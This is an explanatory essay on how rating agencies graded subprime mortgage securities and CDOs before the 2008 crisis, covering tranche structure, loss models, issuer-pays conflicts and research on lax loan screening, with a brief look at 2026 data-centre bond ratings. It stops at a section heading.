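# Credit ratings of novel structured products before the 2007–2008 crisis, and what they teach about certifying AI systems

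## What was rated, by whom, and who paid

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. Three firms dominate the business in the United States: Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. For most of their history they graded the bonds of companies and governments. Then investment banks began turning large numbers of risky home loans into bonds, and wanted those graded too. Between 2000 and 2007 the agencies gave their highest grade, AAA, to trillions of dollars of these bonds, although many of the underlying loans had never been through a national fall in house prices. When prices fell, many borrowers defaulted, and from July 2007 the agencies downgraded the bonds in large numbers.

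The episode is unusually well documented because Congress, regulators, prosecutors and economists all examined it afterwards. It is relevant to certifying the safety of AI systems today, because they also have a short history, and their worst failures may be rare and may happen together.

### From a mortgage payment to a CDO

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond paid from a pool of home loans. For decades, most American RMBS came with a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies the federal government had chartered to support home lending. They charged a fee of about 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points of interest a year, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Investors assumed the government would back both companies, so they treated the bonds as nearly free of credit risk.

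The loans discussed here had no such guarantee. Subprime loans went to borrowers with weak credit, and Alt-A loans went to borrowers with better credit but often incomplete paperwork. If those borrowers stopped paying, some bondholders would lose money, and the bank arranging the deal had to decide in advance which ones.

GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2 is a fairly typical example. In 2006 Goldman Sachs bought 3,949 subprime loans, worth $881 million, from the lender New Century Financial. Goldman transferred them to the trust, a legal entity that would survive the bankruptcy of the other firms involved, and the trust paid for them by issuing bonds. The loans paid 8.30% interest on average, while the bonds cost the trust about 5.55%.

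Of each dollar of interest a New Century borrower paid that summer, about 6 cents went to the firms that collected the payments and administered the trust. Less than 2 cents went to Goldman under an interest-rate swap, a contract that protected the trust if rates rose. Bondholders received about 67 cents. The remaining 25 cents, roughly, was known as excess spread. It covered losses on bad loans, and the owner of the bottom slice of the deal kept whatever was left.

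Repaid principal took another route, because the trust had divided its bonds into tranches, slices that each have their own place in the order of payment and loss. For roughly the first three years all repaid principal went to the senior tranches at the top. Losses that the excess spread could not cover started at the bottom and worked upwards. The deal had this shape:

| S&P grade | Share of the deal | Losses absorbed by others first |
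|---|---|---|
| AAA (five tranches) | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| AA+ to A- (six tranches) | 14.10% | 6.55% |
| BBB+ to BBB- (three tranches) | 3.45% | 3.10% |
| BB+ and BB (two tranches) | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| Unrated | 1.40% | none |

The right-hand column shows each group's subordination, which is one minus the share of the pool that carries that grade or a better one. An investor in the AAA bonds lost nothing until losses, after excess spread, passed 20.65% of the pool. BBB investors began to lose money at 3.10%, and by 6.55% all three of their tranches had lost everything. A tranche's credit enhancement consists of subordination, excess spread and any outside insurance. Much of the work of rating an RMBS was deciding how much enhancement each grade required.

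In a separate report on credit ratings, the inquiry commission's staff described a hypothetical RMBS with much the same proportions, about 80% of it rated AAA. That is the low end of the usual range. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) uses data on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those issued, and puts the AAA share of a typical deal at 80–95%.

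The BBB tranches of the Goldman deal totaled only about $30 million, and such bonds were hard to sell to ordinary investors. Banks created a buyer by setting up a new trust, which gathered lower-rated tranches from many RMBS deals and issued tranches of its own. This second security is a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). In the commission staff's hypothetical CDO, about 76% of the bonds were rated AAA.

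So a homeowner's mortgage payment could pass through an RMBS trust to a BBB tranche, then through a CDO to the owner of a AAA bond, although the underlying loan had not changed. Diversification justified the higher rating, because a CDO's senior investors lose money only if many of the bonds in the pool go bad together, and the agencies assumed this was very unlikely. Bonds seldom fail at once when their borrowers are unrelated, but they may when they depend on the same housing market.

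### What the grades measured

S&P and Fitch used a scale running from AAA through AA, A, BBB and BB down to D for default, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's used Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on, with the numbers 1 to 3 for the finer steps. Bonds rated BBB- (Baa3) or above count as "investment grade", and lower-rated bonds are "speculative", or junk.

The letters line up neatly, but the agencies were measuring different things. S&P graded the probability of default, the chance that a bond would ever miss a payment it owed. Moody's graded expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the money investors lose when a default happens. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default. One is a company's bond whose holders would get back 60 cents on the dollar, so its expected loss is 0.4%. The other is a thin RMBS tranche. The lowest BBB- tranche in the Goldman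 deal covered just 0.80% of the pool, and once losses reached such a tranche they needed to rise only slightly further to wipe it out. Its expected loss is close to the full 1%. On S&P's approach the two bonds deserve the same grade; on Moody's, the tranche deserves a lower one. (Accounts differ on Fitch. Ashcraft and colleagues group it with Moody's, while the Justice Department, in a statement of facts about Moody's, puts it with S&P.)

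Moody's had a table of idealised expected losses for each grade and time span. For an Aaa security over five years, the figure was 0.0016%, or $16 for every $1 million invested. That standard is very demanding and almost impossible to check. If a defaulting Aaa bond cost its holders half their money, the benchmark would allow one default among roughly 31,000 bonds over five years. An analyst would need an enormous sample to tell whether the true rate was on target or ten times too high, and even that would be enough only if the bonds did not tend to default together.

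All three agencies presented the scale as universal. Darcy explains in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* (2009) that investors were supposed to be able to read AAA the same way on a mortgage bond as on a corporate bond. In Moody's data for 1970–2007, the chance of an AAA corporate bond defaulting within a year rounded to zero. New products rated AAA took on the reputation of these bonds, but their own record was only a few years long, and house prices had been rising for nearly all of it.

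### How the sellers came to pay

John Moody published his first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909, and sold them in a book to investors. Investors kept paying for ratings for the next six decades, until the agencies began charging issuers, the sellers of the securities, in the early 1970s. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the US Senate investigators' report on the crisis, also describes this change. In explaining the switch, historians of the industry usually mention the photocopier, which made it easy for investors to share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. They also mention the railroad company Penn Central, whose default on its short-term debt in 1970 left investors nervous and made issuers more willing to pay for a respected outsider's approval.

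Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a security chooses the rating agency and pays its bill. People had noticed this obvious conflict of interest long before 2007, but the model had a respectable defence. It made ratings free to all investors. An agency that rated thousands of companies also did not depend on any one of them, and a reputation for leniency would have cost it far more than a single fee. Darcy describes a pre-crisis consensus that the conflict had not compromised the agencies.

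That defence was built around corporate bonds, but a small group of investment banks arranged most of the mortgage deals. Each bank brought many deals, so an agency that lost one bank could lose a good part of its business. Darcy argues that the combination of this concentration, the market's growth and the way the agencies rated structured products made the old conflict of interest worse.

Issuers had few agencies to choose from. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued almost 99% of all outstanding ratings by 2008, and issuers usually got one rating from S&P and one from Moody's. Both rated the Goldman deal and agreed on every tranche. The three firms' share has fallen only slightly since, to about 95% according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

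### Why a high grade was worth having even if it was wrong

Ratings were valuable partly because they saved investors work. Without them, each investor would have had to make sense of these securities alone, and Wall Street would have found them much harder to sell, according to an opening statement from the 2010 hearings published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

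The rest of the value came from regulation. Since 1936 American bank regulators had restricted banks' purchases of bonds that the agencies judged speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold. To limit whose ratings counted, it created a category of approved agencies, the nationally recognized statistical rating organizations (NRSROs). Other regulators adopted the category. Money-market funds, insurers and many pension funds came under rules or mandates that tied what they could hold, or how much capital they needed, to an NRSRO's rating. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes how such restrictions pushed banks and investors to seek top ratings.

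A 2001 US rule gave banks an incentive to hold highly rated mortgage securities. A bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA or AA mortgage securities it held, compared with $8 for BBB securities and $4 for ordinary home loans on its own books. It could therefore sell its mortgages into a pool, buy back the AAA bonds made from them, and hold less than half the capital against much the same borrowers. The requirement depended on the rating, whether or not it was accurate, so a bank whose own analyst thought a AAA bond deserved an A would still need only $1.60 per $100.

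Buyers usually stop paying a source that gives them bad assessments. Here the sellers paid, and many buyers had reason to want the rating even if the assessment behind it was poor.

### What the law let anyone do about it

Investors who relied on an inaccurate rating had little chance of winning in court. The agencies described their ratings as opinions about relative risk, not guarantees or recommendations to buy. American courts had often given such opinions the same constitutional protection as newspaper editorials. In 1982, the SEC had also exempted NRSROs from the liability that auditors and other experts face for errors in public offering documents.

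For three decades, SEC staff conferred the status of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) by "no-action letter", a promise not to object if brokers used a particular agency's ratings. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the SEC never defined what an NRSRO was. Congress replaced this arrangement with the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*, which required agencies that wanted the status to register, publish statistics on how their ratings had performed, describe their procedures and disclose conflicts of interest. A new applicant also needed certificates from at least ten large investors who had used its ratings for three years, though agencies that already held a no-action letter were exempt from this requirement.

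Congress also barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. The SEC could punish an agency for materially departing from its own published procedures, but it could not require the agency to adopt better ones. An agency that faithfully applied a bad model could not be punished on that ground. There is a reasonable argument for the restriction, since a government that dictates rating methods comes close to dictating ratings and may end up defending them. But it left no public authority responsible for judging whether the methods worked.

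The SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* set out the registration rules in June 2007, after the agencies had rated nearly all of these securities.

### How much they rated

According to figures Darcy cites, lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001, or 8.6% of all new mortgages by value. In 2005 they made more than $600 billion, or 20%.

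According to the commission's staff, Moody's rated 72,461 RMBS tranches worth $4.7 trillion between 2000 and 2007. By value, 90% of them, or more than $4 trillion, were Aaa. Moody's also rated 5,650 CDO tranches worth $736 billion, of which 84% were Aaa. The totals overlap because many of the CDOs consisted of RMBS tranches that Moody's had already rated.

For comparison, if all 72,461 RMBS tranches had been rated Aaa and each default had cost investors half their money, the five-year benchmark would have implied two or three defaults among them. For years the actual defaults gave no cause for alarm. As late as September 15, 2007, two months after the mass downgrades began, S&P's records showed that only 0.04% of the RMBS it had originally rated AAA had ever defaulted, and 1.09% of those it had rated BBB. An auditor checking the AAA ratings against that record would have found almost no defaults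 and no obvious reason to object. This raises the question of how to rate a product with almost no record of failure, or how to check someone else's rating of it.

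## Estimating losses on mortgages that had never been through a downturn

The seller of an RMBS sent the rating agency a file with one row for each loan in the pool. Each row gave the balance, the interest rate, the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and how much proof of income the lender had collected. The agency had to work out from this file how much protection each tranche needed.

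Estimating the losses on a pool of mortgages began with two figures for each loan: the chance that the borrower would default, and the share of the balance the lender would then lose after selling the house. If a loan has a 12.5% chance of default and the lender would lose 40% of the balance in a default, the expected loss is 5% of the balance. The pool's expected loss is the average across all its loans, weighted by size.

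An analyst could then adjust this figure for the originator, the company that had made the loans. If its earlier loans had done worse than their characteristics suggested, the analyst raised the estimate. The agencies did not always make this adjustment. In January 2007 an S&P analyst working on a Goldman Sachs deal asked whether loans from Fremont, a lender with many delinquent borrowers, needed special attention. A colleague replied that S&P treated them no differently from other loans, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

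The expected loss alone cannot justify a AAA rating, because AAA investors lose money only when losses are far above the average. The agency therefore needed a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible loss. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It suits mortgage pools because losses cannot be negative and the worst losses are far above the average.

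The agency then used the loss distribution to size the tranches. It looked for the level of subordination at which the top tranche just met the AAA standard, then did the same for AA, A and BBB. A separate cash-flow analysis accounted for excess spread and the deal's payment rules. The lead analyst then took the results to a committee, which could change them before voting on the ratings.

### A worked example

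Suppose an analyst expects a pool to lose 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5%, and the senior tranche has 20% subordination. For a lognormal loss with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the logarithm of the loss has variance σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and mean μ = ln(m) − σ²/2. The chance that losses exceed a level *K* is

1 − Φ((ln K − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here σ is 0.472 and μ is −3.107, so a 20% loss lies 3.17 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm. The chance of reaching it is about 0.08%, or one in 1,300.

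Now suppose the analyst was too optimistic, and the true mean is 10% with a standard deviation of 5%. A 20% loss is then only 1.70 standard deviations away, and the chance of reaching it is 4.4%, or one in 23. Doubling the average loss has made trouble for the senior tranche nearly 60 times more likely. The middle row of this table shows what happens if the analyst has the mean right and underestimates only the spread:

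| Mean pool loss | Standard deviation | Chance that losses exceed 20% | Expected loss on the senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.08% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 5% | 4.4% | 0.26% |

The expected loss in the first row is fairly close to Moody's five-year benchmark for Aaa, which is 0.0016%. The expected loss in the last row is about 160 times the benchmark. To restore the original level of safety, the deal would need 40% subordination, so the bank could sell only 60% of it as AAA instead of 80%.

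A AAA rating depended on getting both the average loss and the spread of losses across pools about right, and for subprime loans both depended heavily on house prices. A borrower who loses a job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the loan. If prices have fallen, the sale may not raise enough. Years of data from a boom will make the average loss look low, and will also make the spread look narrow because all the pools in the data benefited from rising prices.

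### Moody's: 1,250 scenarios and a multiplier

Moody's built a simulation model called M3, fitted on more than 500,000 loans. For each pool, the model generated 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for house prices, and calculated the pool's loss in each one. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across the scenarios.

At that rate a house gains about 22% in five years, so even a borrower who had put no money down and repaid nothing would owe only 82% of its value. If prices instead fall by 5% a year for three years, the same borrower would owe 117% of the house's value.

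Moody's phased in a subprime version of its mortgage loss model only in late 2006, after lenders had made most of the loans that later went bad. Roger Stein, who led the group that developed it, explained to the inquiry commission's staff how it worked, and FCIC (2010) reproduces the main passages.

Stein's group first estimated from past loans how often borrowers defaulted and how often they repaid early. The predicted losses were lower than Moody's mortgage analysts thought plausible, even on average, so modellers and analysts met weekly to adjust the estimates. They lowered the rate of early repayment, because a repaid loan can no longer default, and made that rate less sensitive to rising house prices. They also treated some types of loan, including those with poor documentation, as riskier than the historical data implied.

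To find how much loss protection a Aaa bond needed, Moody's took the worst of the 1,250 scenarios for the pool and multiplied its loss by more than two. If the worst simulated loss was 10%, the starting point for Aaa protection was above 20%. Analysts could change that figure for a particular deal.

Moody's chose a multiplier that produced losses its analysts and committees found reasonable for a number of representative pools. Stein acknowledged that the historical data gave no guidance on this choice. The commission's interviewer asked what the model was for if expert opinion determined the answer. Stein replied that it made the ratings more transparent and ranked deals consistently. The data helped compare different kinds of loans, but they probably made the overall level of losses look too low.

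Moody's had a decent case for adjusting its historical estimates. Stein argued that a modeller should leave such estimates alone only if the data are plentiful and cover several economic cycles, the model is complete, and the world will not change. None of those conditions held, and Moody's adjustments moved the estimates in the right direction. Stein also reported that later experiments could not produce large enough extreme losses from historical data alone, even when that data included the crisis itself.

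But a model tuned to match a committee's judgment can't show that the committee is too optimistic. If everyone at Moody's thought a 20% loss was about as bad as things could get, the multiplier brought the model's results into line with that view. In November 2007 a Moody's employee complained that the growing number of ad hoc rules was producing models that "ape analysts expectations", according to an email in the exhibits to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

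### S&P: a better model that stayed on the shelf

S&P estimated mortgage losses with a model called LEVELS. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, told Senate investigators that the 1996 version used data on about 250,000 loans. A new version in late 2002 or early 2003 used about 650,000, and by then his staff were collecting data on 2.8 million loans for the next one.

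By early 2004 S&P had a preliminary analysis of the larger data set, which suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some Alt-A and subprime loans. S&P still postponed the update, which Raiter attributed to a lack of staff and computing resources. It made only some adjustments to the old model, in March 2005. As far as Raiter knew, S&P never introduced the version based on 2.8 million loans.

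But according to an S&P email from that same month, version 6.0 could have come out months earlier if S&P had not needed to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share. Its author added that S&P had known for some time that it needed to require more protection for subprime bonds rated B and BB, and for Alt-A bonds rated B, BB and BBB.

Raiter believed that adopting the new model promptly would have made deals with the worst loans uneconomic and might have stopped lenders from making more such loans. This is plausible, since a bank that has to set aside more protection has fewer bonds to sell at a good price. It is less clear that the update would have fixed the AAA ratings. The email's author did not mention AAA bonds, and although the new data set was more than four times larger, most of the additional loans must have come from the same years of rising prices.

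A sample of 2.8 million loans can show precisely which borrowers are more likely to default. It contains much less information about what happens when house prices fall everywhere, because for that question all the loans together amount to roughly one observation.

### What the data could have shown

The agencies' critics and defenders disagree about how far this gap excuses them. The most careful attempt to find out is by Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*. They divided the growth in foreclosures (*f*) over time (*t*) into two parts, using house prices (*p*):

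df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The first term on the right is the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices, and the second is the change in those prices. An analyst could have misjudged either. To test the first, the economists took data available at the end of 2004, fitted the kind of models the industry used, and then fed in the house prices that actually followed.

The analysis began with a database of securitized loans that the industry itself relied on. It had little data on loans made before 1999, covered no period of falling house prices, and contained few examples of some riskier kinds of lending. The share of subprime loans that came with a second mortgage taken out at the same time rose from 8% in 2000–2004 to 23% in 2005.

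Fitted on these data, the model predicted that 7.9% of subprime loans from 2004 and 9.3% of those from 2005 would default within 36 months. This 18% increase was large enough to worry an investor, but the actual increase was far larger, because the 2004 loans defaulted less often than predicted and the 2005 loans defaulted much more often.

Part of the trouble was that the database tracked loans rather than borrowers. If a borrower refinanced twice and then lost the house, the database might show two loans repaid in full and one default, even though the only household involved ended in foreclosure. Struggling borrowers can often refinance during a boom, which increases the number of loans that appear successful.

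Gerardi and colleagues therefore turned to property records from Massachusetts, which follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. These records go back to 1990 and cover the aftermath of a regional bust, in which prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. The rating agencies could have obtained them, although there is no sign that the industry made much use of them. The economists fitted one model on owners from 1990–2004, including the bust, and another on owners from the boom years 2000–2004 only. They then compared the predictions with actual foreclosures, up to the end of 2007, among people who had bought homes with subprime loans:

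| Data used to fit the model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, including a bust | A little over half | One third |
| 2000–2004, boom only | About 85% | 63% |

Surprisingly, the model built only on data from the boom did better than the one built on a longer period that included a downturn. Gerardi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of borrowers. Few people bought homes with subprime loans in the early 1990s, so the longer data set made these buyers look only 3.4 times as likely as others to lose their homes, compared with 5.5 times in the boom-only data. In this case, data on the right product was more useful than data from a real downturn.

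The boom-only model could give some indication of how falling prices would affect foreclosures because some owners had much more equity in their homes than others. Foreclosures rose steeply as equity shrank, and the economists used the model to extend that curve to people who owed more than their homes were worth. This worked partly because they had chosen a curved relationship, and it would have failed with a straight line. They also concede that an analyst who wanted reassurance could have found a reassuring specification.

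The data available in 2004 were good enough to show that a large fall in house prices would be very costly, but not exactly how costly, and the resulting estimates of losses were too low.

### How analysts weighed a fall in prices

Gerardi and colleagues also read what investment banks and rating agencies had written at the time. In August 2005 analysts at one bank, which the economists call Bank B, set out five scenarios for house prices:

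| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% |

Bank B's analysts calculated that typical subprime deals from 2005 would lose 17.1% of their principal in a meltdown scenario, to which they gave a probability of one in twenty. They did not discuss what that outcome would mean for investors. House prices fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 the market prices of such deals implied losses of 17–22%. The analysts had estimated about correctly how much a fall in house prices would increase losses.

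Even that small probability should have caused alarm. In the Goldman deal described earlier, losses of 6.55% after excess spread were enough to wipe out every BBB tranche, so a loss of 17.1% would almost certainly have done the same. A 5% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 5%, but the historical norm for BBB investments was under 1%, according to figures that Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the investigation, gave in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It was possible to see from Bank B's own numbers, without predicting the crash, that bonds of this kind did not deserve their BBB rating.

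S&P made nearly the opposite mistake, underestimating the losses that a realistic fall in house prices would cause. In September 2005 it tested its ratings against a harsh scenario in which prices fell over two years by 30% for half of each pool and by 10% for the other half. It calculated that the deals would lose only 5.82% and that no investment-grade bond would default or be downgraded. In May 2006 it repeated the exercise with a mild recession added, and still found no downgrades among A-rated bonds and few among those rated BBB.

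Analysts at Bank A ran S&P's first scenario through their own model and got losses more than twice as high. They said in print that S&P greatly understated the risk, but this did not trouble them because they thought a national fall in house prices was very unlikely. American prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. In June 2005 the bank had declined to project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5% a year because its data contained no meaningful declines.

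Gerardi and colleagues conclude that most analysts, with S&P as the exception, understood what a crash would do but did not expect one. Deborah Lucas, an economist whose comment appeared with the paper, was not persuaded that a crash was unexpected. She thought published bank research was weak evidence of what investors believed. Investment banks were selling these securities, so their research may not have been frank about their fears. Other market indicators suggested to her that many investors knew large losses were possible and took the risk deliberately. The distinction matters less for the rating agencies, because a AAA rating is a claim about unlikely events and it was their job to take a scenario with a 5% chance seriously.

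### What a rater can do without a record

A rater that lacks data on a new product can use data from similar products, stress its loss estimate, cap the rating or refuse to rate the product. The agencies relied on the first two.

Borrowing evidence from other loans requires a judgement about which loans are similar enough. The Massachusetts results show how easily this goes wrong, because homeowners in the early 1990s had been through a fall in prices but too few of them had subprime loans. It may help to combine sources. An analyst could estimate the effect of falling prices from the earlier bust and the extra risk of subprime buyers from the recent boom. But this wouldn't show whether subprime buyers respond more strongly to falling prices than other buyers do.

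Stress tests have a similar weakness, because someone has to choose the scenario and estimate the losses it would cause. S&P chose a severe scenario, but the losses its model predicted barely rose. Moody's avoided this problem by multiplying the loss directly, but had no evidence for the size of the multiplier. A useful check is to have a rival estimate losses under the same scenario, as Bank A's analysts effectively did for S&P. A twofold disagreement about losses shows how uncertain the estimates are, and a cautious rater would have used the higher figure to set protection.

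A cap requires much less modelling. The agency decides that no bond of a certain type can be rated above, say, single-A until it has been through a recession, however good the estimates look. Some safe bonds will get a lower rating than they deserve, which costs their sellers money, but the agency does not have to defend a probability of one in a thousand using data from a few good years. A cap at single-A would have ruled out the AAA rating that most of each subprime RMBS deal received.

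An agency can also decline to rate a product at all. Richard Michalek, who worked on CDOs and similar products at Moody's from 1999 to 2007, told the Senate investigators that his group became steadily less willing to decline. Sellers could take their business to a competitor, as they also could if only one agency imposed a cap.

### Data centres in 2026

Agencies now face much the same choice with bonds backed by data centres, the buildings that house computers for cloud services and AI. The rent pays the investors. At first these bonds had no established rating method, so many agencies combined their criteria for commercial property with those for fibre-optic networks, and often capped the resulting rating, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm. KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, released its first dedicated method in January. KBRA estimates how much cash the buildings can sustainably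 produce, then tests whether that would still pay the bondholders under stress.

The two largest agencies disagree about whether to cap ratings on data centre deals. S&P rates these deals no higher than A+, while Moody's has set no limit (GlobalCapital, *Moody's unveils data center ratings methodology with no ratings cap*). In February 2026, *Moody's triple-A rated Compass deal sets benchmark for hyperscale data center ABS* (Canini, 2026) covered a top rating for bonds backed by very large data centres. Another triple-A deal that came to market in 2026 depended on a single redeveloped building in Illinois.

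GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* sets out a reasonable case for high ratings before siding with S&P. Many of the tenants are companies such as Microsoft, which has a triple-A rating, and demand for cloud computing seems unlikely to fall soon. Microsoft also has a long credit record, which subprime borrowers never had, but that record is only relevant to the rent Microsoft has agreed to pay. If bondholders also depend on new leases after the current ones end, they are relying on a forecast of computing demand. An AI slump could hurt many data centres at once, so spreading the money over more buildings would help only a little.

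GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* (2026) says one clear difference from the mortgage boom is that many people are now pointing out the risks. GlobalCapital admits that it was not among the sceptics during the boom. In January 2007 it published an article that was glowing about CDOs, except for conceding that one exotic new security was probably not triple-A in the way the Swiss government was.

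## Checking the loan data, and how lenders shaped it to fit the models

The agencies relied on the seller's file of loans for every loss estimate. In August 2007, SEC staff began examining how S&P, Moody's and Fitch had rated subprime RMBS and the CDOs linked to them. The staff's July 2008 summary reported that none of the three agencies had tried to verify the accuracy or quality of the loan data during the review period, which began in January 2004. The SEC repeated the summary's main findings to the Senate a year later.

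This broke no rule, because agencies did not have to check the loans, require the issuer to check them, or ask for the results if the issuer had. In February 2009 the SEC began requiring agencies to disclose whether and how they relied on checks of the underlying loans. An agency that relied on none could still issue ratings if it disclosed that.

### What the loan reviewers found

Banks that bought loans did hire outside firms to compare a sample of the files with the lender's own guidelines. Clayton Holdings was one of the largest of these firms. The inquiry commission's final report, published in 2011, gives Clayton's results for about 911,000 loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. Of these, 54% met the guidelines, 18% fell short but had strengths that made up for it, and 28% failed. Banks accepted 39% of the loans that failed, or about 11% of all the loans reviewed.

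Banks sometimes picked riskier-looking loans for review, so the failure rate may have been lower in whole pools than in the samples. But loans outside the sample could go into a pool without review, and the guidelines that a loan met might have been very loose.

Clayton's former president, Keith Johnson, told the commission that he offered the firm's findings to the rating agencies and they turned him down. Johnson thought an agency that used the data would have lost business to the others. He was trying to sell a product, but his account fits the SEC's finding that the agencies relied on the information the sponsor gave them.

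### Loans that look good on paper

A lender can make a loan look safer to a rating model than it is without entering any false numbers. The loan file records "hard" information, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value). A loan officer who interviews the borrower may also learn "soft" information, for instance that the borrower's job is at risk or that the appraiser was generous. Gathering soft information takes effort, and a buyer who sees only the file will not pay for it.

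Suppose an interview costs $1,000 and would screen out the 5% of applicants whose loans would each lose $50,000. A lender that keeps all its loans avoids an average of $2,500 in losses per applicant by interviewing. If it sells 30% of its loans, at a price that doesn't depend on whether it interviews applicants, it saves $1,750, which is still more than the interview costs. If it sells 85%, it saves only $375 and would save money by stopping the interviews. The loan files would look the same as before, but more borrowers would default.

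Those percentages are close to the real ones. About 30% of new subprime loans went into securities in 1997, and almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). Rajan, Seru and Vig formalized this argument and tested it on subprime loans to home buyers.

They began with a logit model, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and fitted it on loans made in 1997–2000, when lenders still kept most of what they lent. It predicted default within 24 months from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then applied the same model, unchanged, to later loans. In this table the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the average error they reported:

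| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004, the predicted default rate halved, but actual defaults fell only slightly. Borrowers had improved on paper, with the average credit score rising from 611 to 639.

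Falling house prices cannot explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national prices were higher two years later. They explain a good part of the errors on later loans. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year, the error for 2006 loans fell from 25.5 points to 15.1. When they also added the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no analyst could have known, it fell to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the same two steps cut the error from 14.7 points to 8.3 and then to 4.9.

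Two further tests support the idea that soft information had been lost. A model fitted on the earliest low-documentation loans, those made without full proof of income or assets, predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 to within one percentage point, so the method worked while securitization was still low. For 2006 loans, the refitted models were off by 20.1 percentage points on low-documentation loans but only 9.8 on fully documented ones, although lenders made both kinds in much the same places. Losing soft information would hurt predictions more for low-documentation loans, because an interview matters most when the file contains little else.

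The evidence that securitization caused the failure is weaker. Securitization rose over these years, but so did the use of second mortgages and much else, and six annual figures are too few to separate their effects. Default models have also failed in a period when private securitization barely existed. False entries in the file would also produce much the same pattern as missing interviews.

Whatever the cause, recorded information no longer meant what it had in the 1990s. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated from past behaviour can fail once people have reason to behave differently. Collecting more years of data does not solve it, and Rajan and colleagues point out that doing so may make the predictions worse, by mixing loans from lenders who screened carefully with loans from lenders who did not.

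### The 620 threshold

A sharper test of the same idea compares nearly identical borrowers. American lenders rely on the FICO credit score, which mostly falls between 500 and 800. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned lenders against lending to borrowers who scored below 620. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that investors in private mortgage pools kept using this rule of thumb, so a loan to someone who scored 621 was easier to sell than one to someone who scored 619.

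Keys and colleagues examined more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001–2006. Among low-documentation loans, the pools held over twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above the line should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate within two years was about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, against an average of 5%. Fully documented loans had a similar threshold at 600, where the number of loans also doubled, but they found no significant difference in defaults there.

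Researchers dispute why lenders were less careful above 620. The database contained only securitized loans, so a doubling in their number above the line could mean either that lenders sold a larger share of their loans there or that they made more of them. The 2014 article *Securitization and moral hazard* favours the second explanation. It argues that lenders, in response to guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had adopted their own rule of screening applicants more closely below 620. Closer screening would leave fewer and better loans below the line even if lenders never sold any. The jump in defaults above it would then be real, but it would not show that securitization had caused lax screening.

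Keys and colleagues reply with good evidence from New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 that made it harder to securitize subprime loans. The jumps at 620 in loan numbers and defaults shrank while the states strictly enforced these laws, and returned soon after the laws were revoked. If the cutoff had been a screening rule unrelated to selling loans, the jumps should not have changed. But the laws could also have directly changed how lenders treated applicants, so this evidence does not quite settle the question. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a later study that included loans banks had kept, again found that securitization had affected screening of low-documentation subprime borrowers.

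I'd be wary of treating the threshold as proof of the cause. Either explanation is a problem for a rater, though, because a model that rates loans with higher scores as safer ranks the risk of these loans in the wrong order.

### Pools with good averages

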